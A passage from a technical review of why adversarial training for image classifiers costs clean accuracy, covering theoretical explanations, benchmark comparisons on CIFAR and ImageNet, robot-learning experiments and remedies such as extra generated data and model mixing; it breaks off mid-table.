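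Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit on the data needed. If some classifier is robust to l-infinity changes of size δ, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to average 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size. For CIFAR-10 images with δ = 16/255, this limit has about 3,700 digits, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. But real images have far more structure than a random rule, and a network that exploits that structure should need far fewer examples.

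Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had earlier found a gap in a much more ordinary setting, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The two classes are normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread in every direction. The researchers set the spread so that a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier's weights are just that example multiplied by its label.

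To see why this isn't robust, suppose there are 10,000 features with means of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5. Each weight should be +1 or −1, but estimating it from a single example gives a typical error of 5. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 pushes each one against its weight, so the errors add up and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples makes the weights accurate enough for more than 99% robust accuracy.

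In this setting, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust accuracy. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no algorithm achieves robust accuracy noticeably better than guessing, whatever model it uses. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. With enough data the trade-off disappears, because the ideal weights are both accurate and robust.

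The amount of data needed for robustness can also depend on the type of model. Schmidt and colleagues consider a second distribution in which every feature is +1 or −1 and only slightly more likely than not to match the pattern for its class. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs no extra data. MNIST images are mostly pure black and white, and with an added rounding step, robust training needed far fewer MNIST examples.

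### Correct examples that make a classifier worse

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but not yet why adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy compared with standard training on the same images. Perturbed images with correct labels look like extra training data, so one would expect them to help.

Raghunathan and colleagues show that adding correctly labeled perturbed examples to the training set can reduce accuracy. In their simplest example, the correct answer is a weighted sum of three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1), which gets only the first weight wrong.

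Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest solution is then (½, ½, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼·1 + ¼·10 = 2.75.

More generally, if the first two true weights θ₁ and θ₂ have a positive sum and the first two inputs have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example raises the error exactly when

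λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

The true weights fit every example perfectly, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this task. The harm occurs because the procedure favors small weights regardless of how much each input varies. The harm can't occur if the inputs all vary equally, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

Raghunathan and colleagues give an example closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, flat around each common input, and the learner fits a smooth curve to a few points. Standard training produces nearly a straight line, which follows the overall trend well. Adding perturbed points to the training data forces the curve to be flat around each original point. The curve then fits the steps in the training data but has large errors where examples are scarce.

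This explanation predicts that the drop in clean accuracy from robust training shrinks as the training set grows. The researchers found such a trend on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations. The explanation also suggests that extra unlabelled images could reduce the drop, since they show where the curve is wrong.

### How much a bound can attribute to non-robust features

None of these results isolates the contribution of each feature. Liu (2026) tries to do so in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, a chapter that covers both kinds of computer. The classifier's score is a sum of contributions from separate features. Liu assumes that a perturbation leaves the robust contributions unchanged and reverses the sign of the non-robust ones, and measures performance by the average of the label times the score. The difference between clean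 and perturbed performance is then

2 · |E[y · (sum of the non-robust contributions)]|.

The invented classifier, for example, adds shape and texture. Over all photographs, label times feature averaged 0.70 for shape and 0.60 for texture, so clean performance is 1.30. Reversing the texture's sign reduces it to 0.10, a drop of 1.20, which is twice the texture's usefulness.

Liu extends this to any loss that changes by at most K per unit of score, where the difference is at most K times as large. The printed version averages the non-robust contributions before taking the absolute value. It should take the absolute values first and then average them, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel in the average and still change a non-linear loss.

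Liu concludes that the trade-off is due entirely to non-robust features and would vanish without them. But this already follows from the assumption that robust contributions stay fixed. More importantly, the formula compares one classifier's performance on clean and perturbed inputs, while a developer needs to compare two classifiers on clean inputs, one with robust training and one without. Liu's formula would give a difference of zero for a classifier that used only the shape, however many clean photographs it got wrong. Liu comes closer to the developer's question with a conjecture that high clean accuracy based on useful non-robust features limits how high robust accuracy can be.

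Non-robust features can also mislead a standard network on unaltered photographs, as in *Natural Jammers*. Removing them therefore fixes some errors on clean images and causes others, and the loss in clean accuracy is the net effect.

### Telling the causes apart

The theorems point to four possible causes of the cost in clean accuracy, which call for different responses.

| Cause | Where it provably occurs | What would remove the cost | Evidence that would point to it |
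|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution | One strong and many weak features (Tsipras and colleagues) | Nothing, short of a smaller budget | The cost levels off above zero as data and networks grow |
| Too few data | Hidden random rule (Prach and Lampert) | More examples | Robust accuracy is high on training images and low on new ones, and the cost shrinks with more data |
| The model class | A proof by Nakkiran, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, for models too simple to be both accurate and robust | A larger or different model | The model can't fit even its training images robustly, or another architecture does better on the same data |
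| The training procedure | Preference for small weights (Raghunathan and colleagues) | A different procedure | Another procedure finds a more accurate and equally robust classifier with the same data and architecture |

The clearest evidence on real images concerns how well networks generalise from their training data. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy against PGD was about 93% on training images but 44% on test images, so its robustness failed to generalise. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, a gap of about 16 points, compared with about 6 points under standard training.

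The same figures make it unlikely that these networks are too small. Prach and Lampert also found that architectures built for robustness can fit their training images robustly, and can generalise well when they don't have to be robust. The model class could still be part of the problem, because a network can memorise robust answers for 50,000 images and still be a poor match for the rule that extends them to new ones, as the linear classifiers were for Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution.

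The effects of limited data and of the training procedure are hard to separate, because the procedure's bias toward some classifiers matters only when several fit the data. In Raghunathan and colleagues' example, either more data or a different bias would remove the loss of accuracy. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites a proof that gradient-based training of small two-layer networks can produce an accurate but non-robust classifier even when a robust one exists. That proof concerns standard training and explains why networks are fragile, but it doesn't show that making them robust must reduce accuracy.

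Experiments that vary the size of the training set conflict on whether more data reduces the accuracy lost to adversarial training, so they don't settle whether part of that loss is inherent. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss shrank with more data. Both groups included CIFAR-10 and l-infinity perturbations, so a difference in dataset or norm doesn't explain the disagreement. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Min and colleagues that allows for both trends. In that result, the loss first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero if the adversary is weak, but it never disappears if the adversary is strong enough to change the true label.

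A rising or falling trend in the accuracy gap over the range researchers have tested can't show how large the gap will end up. To prove that some of it is inherent, they would need to know the best possible clean accuracy with and without the robustness requirement, and nobody knows either for natural photographs. For small images at the usual perturbation budgets, the best-supported cause is a shortage of data, so the amount of accuracy a developer gives up today may not be fixed.

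## How much accuracy does robust training cost today?

Researchers can measure how much clean accuracy robust training loses today, though nobody knows how small that loss could become. Most papers on adversarial training report a robust network's clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of a standard network of the same kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using published accuracies for the standard networks. Its datasets include CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

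### Robust and standard networks compared

The table gives the mean gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and three kinds of standard network.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture, where known | Gap to the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
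| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gaps to the best standard models are larger because, besides having a different training objective, those models tend to have better architectures, and many trained on huge additional collections of images. On ImageNet, the best model, Google's CoCa, scores 91.0%, while the standard versions of the architectures that robust models use have a median score of 83.1%. Bunzel also tried excluding models with extra training data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%, apparently because the filter did not exclude CoCa, which had trained on billions of other images.

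Someone choosing between existing models faces the larger accuracy gap, but the architecture-matched gap better estimates the effect of adversarial training itself.

That estimate is rougher than it looks, because for 94 of the models Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related architecture, or proxy, instead. Many of the best robust models are WideResNet-70-16 networks, which have 70 layers and 16 times the usual width. Bunzel's proxy for these is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.3% on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, another small network, scores 96.0%, so the proxy probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training. Among robust models with an l2 budget, the best one with an exact match is still 0.8 points less accurate than its standard counterpart. A few l2 models beat their proxies by up to 0.4 points, but that doesn't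 show that robust training can avoid losing accuracy.

Proxy matching seems to have introduced a mistake on CIFAR-100. Bunzel places a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scored 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. On CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The gap of 17.5 points is therefore too large, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is more trustworthy, though it rests on only ten models.

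The ImageNet figure may instead understate the accuracy lost to robust training. Bunzel took many of the standard accuracies from networks trained with their original recipes rather than later, improved ones, so some robust models are compared with standard networks that could have been more accurate.

These averages also include robust models from 2018 to 2024, and four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an l-infinity budget have robust accuracy below 2%. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, and the gap to the best standard model of the time fell from 25 points to about 14. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity group average 93.7% clean accuracy. They are 5.9 points below the best standard model, which is about half the gap for the whole group.

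### The leading models

In spring 2026, the top CIFAR entries on RobustBench still dated from 2023 and 2024. The table compares them with a standard network and two of the strongest robust ImageNet models.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 73.1% |
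| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |

For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, the leading robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the standard network that RobustBench lists. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network is far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. A standard network of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably score higher than the listed network's 94.8%. Bunzel's best standard model scores 99.5%.

 

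MixedNUTS ranks third for robust accuracy among CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench and has the highest clean accuracy of the top three, at 83.1%. That is higher than the 80.75% of a standard WideResNet-28-10, but MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a standard one and uses extra training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness on accuracy.

All of these models remain far from fully robust. Attacks within the budget still defeat the CIFAR-10 leader on more than a quarter of images and the CIFAR-100 leader on more than half.

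For the CIFAR models, the table gives the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. Croce and colleagues accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence because AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model because it scores 75.3% against AutoAttack. A stronger attack lowers this to 73.1%, which puts it in second place. Another CIFAR-10 entry, from 2021, drops from 71.3% to 64.2%.

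The ImageNet figures are AutoAttack results from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). They come from a random sample of 1,000 images, which is too few to show whether Swin-L, a vision transformer, or ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, performs better. A robust ResNet-101 in the same comparison, with less than a quarter as many parameters, has 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy. The larger networks score higher on both measures, but they were also trained for longer and with stronger data augmentation.

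### What the net loss hides

A robust network whose clean accuracy is a few points lower than a standard network's can still correctly classify some images that the standard network gets wrong. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-50 with robust versions on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. "Lost" images are those that only the standard network classifies correctly, and "gained" images are those that only the robust network does.

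| l2 training budget | Lost | Gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.61% | 4.63% | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 10.00% | 4.28% | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 16.93% | 3.61% | 13.3 points |

At a budget of 1, replacing the standard network with the robust one would cause 5,002 new errors in this test set and correct 2,140. Accuracy would fall by a net 5.7 points, but one image in seven would change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

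Zhang and colleagues attribute the robust network's corrections to misleading fine detail, because filtering it out let the standard network correctly classify 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right. But the same filter made the standard network misclassify about 15% of the images that both networks had got right. With a stronger filter, it correctly classified only 23.7% of the images that it alone had got right before filtering, so fine detail seems to help on many photographs and hurt on others.

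When they transplanted this detail into other photographs, the wrong label carried over 0.17% of the time, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Splitting a gained image and reassembling its own parts preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time, so the procedure didn't destroy the effect. The low rate fits their view that the detail has to line up with its own picture, but the coarse structure may instead have caused many of the errors. The test also used only recipient photographs that both networks had classified correctly, which would make any wrong label hard to transfer.

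Attributing the gained images to non-robust features has a more basic problem. Two standard networks trained from different random starting weights also make different mistakes, even when their overall accuracy is the same. If each correctly classified about 4% of images that the other got wrong, the 4.28% would need no special explanation. The paper's main experiments don't include this comparison.

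Several of its results suggest that such disagreement accounts for a good part of the gains. The gained share falls slightly as the budget rises, although stronger robust training should remove more of the misleading patterns. Stronger training also causes new errors, however, which could hide a benefit. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the gained group and added 873 others. The standard network's average confidence was 52% on gained images, compared with 66% on lost ones, so many of its errors were probably close calls. Training a second standard ResNet-50 wouldn't change the net loss much, but it would show how many gains to expect by chance and how much of the turnover comes from robust training.

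### Robots

Some of the worst reported losses of accuracy come from robots. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads gestures from a camera to switch the robot on or off. The researchers fine-tuned this network with different budgets and counted how often a misread gesture switched the robot's mode in seven test scenarios.

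| Training budget, l-infinity | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean validation accuracy | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The network went from 2 errors to 18 without becoming robust. Its 32.5% accuracy on attacked training images is about what guessing among three gesture classes would give. The researchers had only 1,825 training images and fine-tuned only the last few layers, so the network had little chance to replace the fragile features it had already learned.

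A second network steers the robot using distances from a laser scanner. After standard training, it completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The researchers then trained it with a guarantee that it would never drive the robot forward when the scanner detected something within 20 cm. Under three increasingly strict versions of this rule, it completed five, four and none of the scenarios. The rule covers a wide range of scanner readings, not just small changes to real ones, so the drop in completed scenarios is mainly due to the strict safety guarantee.

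*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, tested 456 models with larger networks and newer training methods. Most standard networks steered a simulated car through 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road. No network trained with a large perturbation budget could drive safely.

The gesture task gave more encouraging results. The table shows clean accuracy on newly collected images and robust accuracy on the original validation images under an attack of 8/255.

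| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial at 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Large, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial at 8/255 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. That fits the ResNet-50 but not ViT-Large, a vision transformer that lost no clean accuracy when training also perturbed its weights. The robust ViT-Large was about five points behind the best standard network, a smaller transformer with 94.1%. It also fell just short of the 90% that earlier trials suggested the robot needs. The attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so 89.7% is probably too high an estimate of its robustness.

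## What reduces the accuracy cost?

Remedies for the loss of accuracy in robust training address different causes. Extra images should help if there is too little training data, larger networks if the model class is too limited, and new objectives if the training procedure selects the wrong classifier. A developer can also accept lower accuracy in one network and combine that network with a second, standard one. Any method can raise clean accuracy by giving up robustness, as lowering β does in TRADES. A real improvement raises the best clean accuracy available at a given level of robust accuracy.

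### Unlabelled images

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example was enough for high clean accuracy, while robust accuracy took about ten. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in such tasks the extra examples don't need labels, though the number required may be larger by a constant factor. A classifier trained on the labelled data is accurate enough on ordinary inputs to label the rest. Some of its labels will be wrong, but even if a third are, they cancel out only half of the correct ones, and the other half still moves the weights in the right direction. The random errors in the weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

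Extra data help robust training more than standard training because they reduce small errors in the model's weights. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs but add up under attack.

The practical version is robust self-training. The developer trains a standard network on the labelled images, uses it to label a large set of new images, and then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, using a classifier to select pictures that fit CIFAR-10's ten classes.

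Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images to compare several kinds of training on a WideResNet-28-10. The table gives robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
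| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points with standard training and by 4.5 points with adversarial training, which narrowed the gap between the two from 7.9 points to 4.6. The gap between standard training and TRADES narrowed from 11.2 points to 6.7, so about 60% of each gap remained.

An experiment on SVHN supports the claim that labels on the extra images matter little. With 73,000 labelled images, Carmon and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 4/255. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%. But returns diminish as more images are added. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the gain of 500,000.

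Unlabelled images can also correct a bias in the training procedure. In Raghunathan and colleagues' example with three weights, adding a correctly labelled training point raised the average squared error from 1 to 2.75. Of all the weights that fit the same two training points, robust self-training picks those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the standard model's. Here those weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and the error is 0.09. The improvement comes from the unlabelled inputs, which show that the second coordinate varies more than the first, so an error in its weight increases the average error more.

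Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with noiseless answers and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a larger clean error than standard training. This result does not fully hold for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training beat standard training on clean images for small perturbation budgets, but at 8/255 it was 3.4 points less accurate than even a standard network trained without the extra images.

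### Generated images

Suitable unlabelled images aren't always available. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead generated extra images with a diffusion model trained only on the original training set. The model takes a class as input, so every image comes with a label. The table shows results for a WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured against AutoAttack. The figures without generated images come from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues.

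| Generated images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| 1 million | 92.0% | 65.5% | 70.2% | 38.7% |
| 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The networks trained on more generated images also trained for longer, so the improvement isn't due to the images alone. Image quality also matters. With 100 million images from an older diffusion model, the same architecture reached only 88.7% clean and 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

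It is a bit surprising that the generated images help, since the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues find that the generated images prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. Part of the accuracy cost therefore seems to come from how adversarial training uses a fixed set of photographs, not just from how many there are.

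Generated images help far more when the model that produces them was trained on additional data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a diffusion model trained on that dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. A million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the much larger dataset that contains Tiny-ImageNet, raised clean accuracy to 65.2% and robust accuracy to 31.3%.

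### Larger networks and more computation

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the test loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

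where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrink the second, while E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

With good images, the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the WideResNet-70-16 in the table above was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 93.1% clean and 71.6% robust accuracy. A larger run produced a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time.

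Scaling alone looks very unlikely to solve the problem completely. Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating this far from one family of networks on one dataset gives only weak evidence for the exact ceiling, but it does suggest that returns diminish quickly. The loss in the formula also combines clean and robust performance, so it can't be used to forecast clean accuracy separately.

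### When an attack changes what the picture shows

To check whether a ceiling below 100% made sense, three research team members and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The people named the original class for about 64% of them. Assuming they would classify all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

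Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning they no longer recognisably showed the original class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named that class, or if one person named it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

The match between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence, since the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted and comes from only three researchers. The invalid images still matter because the argument that a robust classifier could be as accurate as a standard one assumes that perturbations never change what a picture shows. At 8/255, that assumption seems to fail for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, at least when the attack targets a strongly robust network. Excluding those images raises the best network's robust accuracy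 from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. If so, adversarial training trains the network on some wrong labels, which might reduce its clean accuracy. A smaller perturbation budget for the affected images might fix this problem, but more data wouldn't.

### Pretraining on web images

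The largest test of scale so far uses CLIP, a type of model that learns to match web images with their captions and can then classify a photograph by comparing it with class names. Earlier methods for making CLIP robust, such as TeCoA and FARE, adversarially fine-tune a pretrained model on ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead built ΔCLIP by using perturbed images throughout the image network's pretraining, on about a billion captioned web images. To limit the computation, they began with small images and two attack steps, and ended with larger images and four steps.

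| Model | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust, 4/255 | Finding the right caption, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, standard | 76.6% | 0% | 58.0% |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| FARE, fine-tuned at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 68.4% |

Wang, Xie and colleagues say ΔCLIP loses little or no performance on clean images. It scores only 1.8 points below OpenAI's model on ImageNet and beats it at matching images with captions, but it is larger and was trained on more images, with some synthetic captions. A standard model with the same advantages would probably score higher, so this comparison doesn't isolate how much performance is lost to robustness. The comparison with TeCoA, a fine-tuned model, is more informative. TeCoA keeps its accuracy on ImageNet, which it was fine-tuned on, but loses much of the original model's ability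 to match images with captions.

Size doesn't by itself make a model robust to worst-case perturbations within a budget, against which OpenAI's CLIP scored 0%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but its attacks are random perturbations, masks and other image changes, not worst-case perturbations.

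Two results from outside pure image classification indicate that training has to prepare a model for attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained text classifiers of several sizes with a weak attack that inserts random tokens, but a stronger attack still succeeded at least 10% of the time against every one of them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that take both images and text. More computation per answer could make these models more robust if their training supported it, but better performance on clean data did not by itself improve performance under attack.

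### Smaller budgets for some images

An attack at the full budget may be too strong for a training image close to the decision boundary. Some methods perturb such images less or give them less weight in the loss, while others give them more weight.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested smaller perturbations on some of the training images, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They selected the images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make it misclassify. Shrinking the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly affected robust accuracy, and clean accuracy improved when the perturbation size was well chosen. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust.

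The method therefore limits perturbations to a smaller fixed size for images near the decision boundary, and adds a second term to the loss. For this term, it attacks two altered copies of a photograph, such as different crops, and blends the attacked copies. The network's output for the blend should match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies. The network's internal activations may change under a perturbation as long as the final label stays the same, so the method may let the network use more fragile features than ordinary adversarial training does.

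The next table compares methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at 8/255. The figures come from several papers, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Emphasis on images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Same as others | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| MMA | Less | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| HAT | Less | 59.2% | 23.8% |
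| TE | Less | 56.5% | 26.3% |
| GAIRAT | More | 58.4% | 17.5% |
| MAIL | More | 60.7% | 22.4% |
| Robust Alignment | Less | 58.5% | 25.7% |

Most of these methods raise clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. Robust Alignment improves both, by 2.0 and 0.6 points here and by 0.8 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the activations. Their experiment with smaller perturbations fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that full-size attacks leave some images with the wrong label.

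### One network for several budgets

A network could also learn to handle several budgets and switch between them. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built one that takes the expected budget as an extra input. A small module rescales and shifts the activations based on this input. They trained the network with budgets picked at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

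One version, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, had 92.1% clean accuracy and 43.5% accuracy against PGD at 8/255. Together, these figures overstate the improvement because they come from different settings of the extra input, which the user has to set according to how strong the attack will be. The table shows the paper's main version with the setting held fixed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
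|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 26.8% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Multi-level network, set to 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% | – |
| Multi-level network, set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% | 25.3% |

At the 8/255 setting, the multi-level network does well against PGD, but its accuracy is 20 points lower against AutoAttack, which suggests some gradient masking. Ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 gives higher accuracy both on clean inputs and against AutoAttack. Even these baselines look weak, because Wang, Ye and colleagues got 46.7% accuracy against AutoAttack from ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The method is a convenient way to store several trade-offs in one network, but there is no good evidence that it improves any of them at 8/255.

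### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave both the robust and the standard network as they are and average their output probabilities:

p(class) = (1 − α)·p_standard(class) + α·p_robust(class), with α of at least ½.

This can work because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard networks are often very confident in wrong answers under attack, so Bai and colleagues replace the standard network's confidence in its chosen class with a probability of 1. When the two networks disagree, the combined prediction then follows the robust network only if that network gives its own class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the standard network's class. With α = 0.6, the difference has to exceed 67 percentage points.

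Suppose the standard network correctly labels an unaltered photograph "dog", while the robust one gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 45%. The robust network's 5-point lead for "cat" is too small to override the standard network, so the mixture answers "dog". An attack then makes the standard network answer "cat", but the robust one gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%. This 85-point lead is large enough to override the standard network, so the mixture still answers "dog". If the attack could reduce that lead to 50 points, the mixture would answer "cat", although the robust network alone would have been right.

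To make such failures rarer, MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's outputs to widen the difference between confident and doubtful answers. The transformation has only three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an l-infinity budget in Bunzel's comparison, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best standard model, 4.3 points below it.

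In choosing the three numbers, Bai and colleagues assume that the standard network is right about every clean image that the robust one gets right. In the ImageNet comparison in *Natural Jammers*, a robust network was right and a standard one wrong on about 4% of photographs. A mixture will misclassify some of these photographs when the robust network isn't confident enough to outweigh the standard one.

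When a standard network is mixed with a robust one, the standard network still uses all the non-robust features, and its prediction is the final one whenever the robust network has low confidence. The robust network only limits how much damage an attacker can do by changing those features.

### Which remedies move the frontier

The table gives the change in each measure, in percentage points, from a comparable starting point. The robust figures are for perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack for every row except unlabelled images, which used PGD.

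| Remedy | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 unlabelled images, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | +4.5 | +12.7 |
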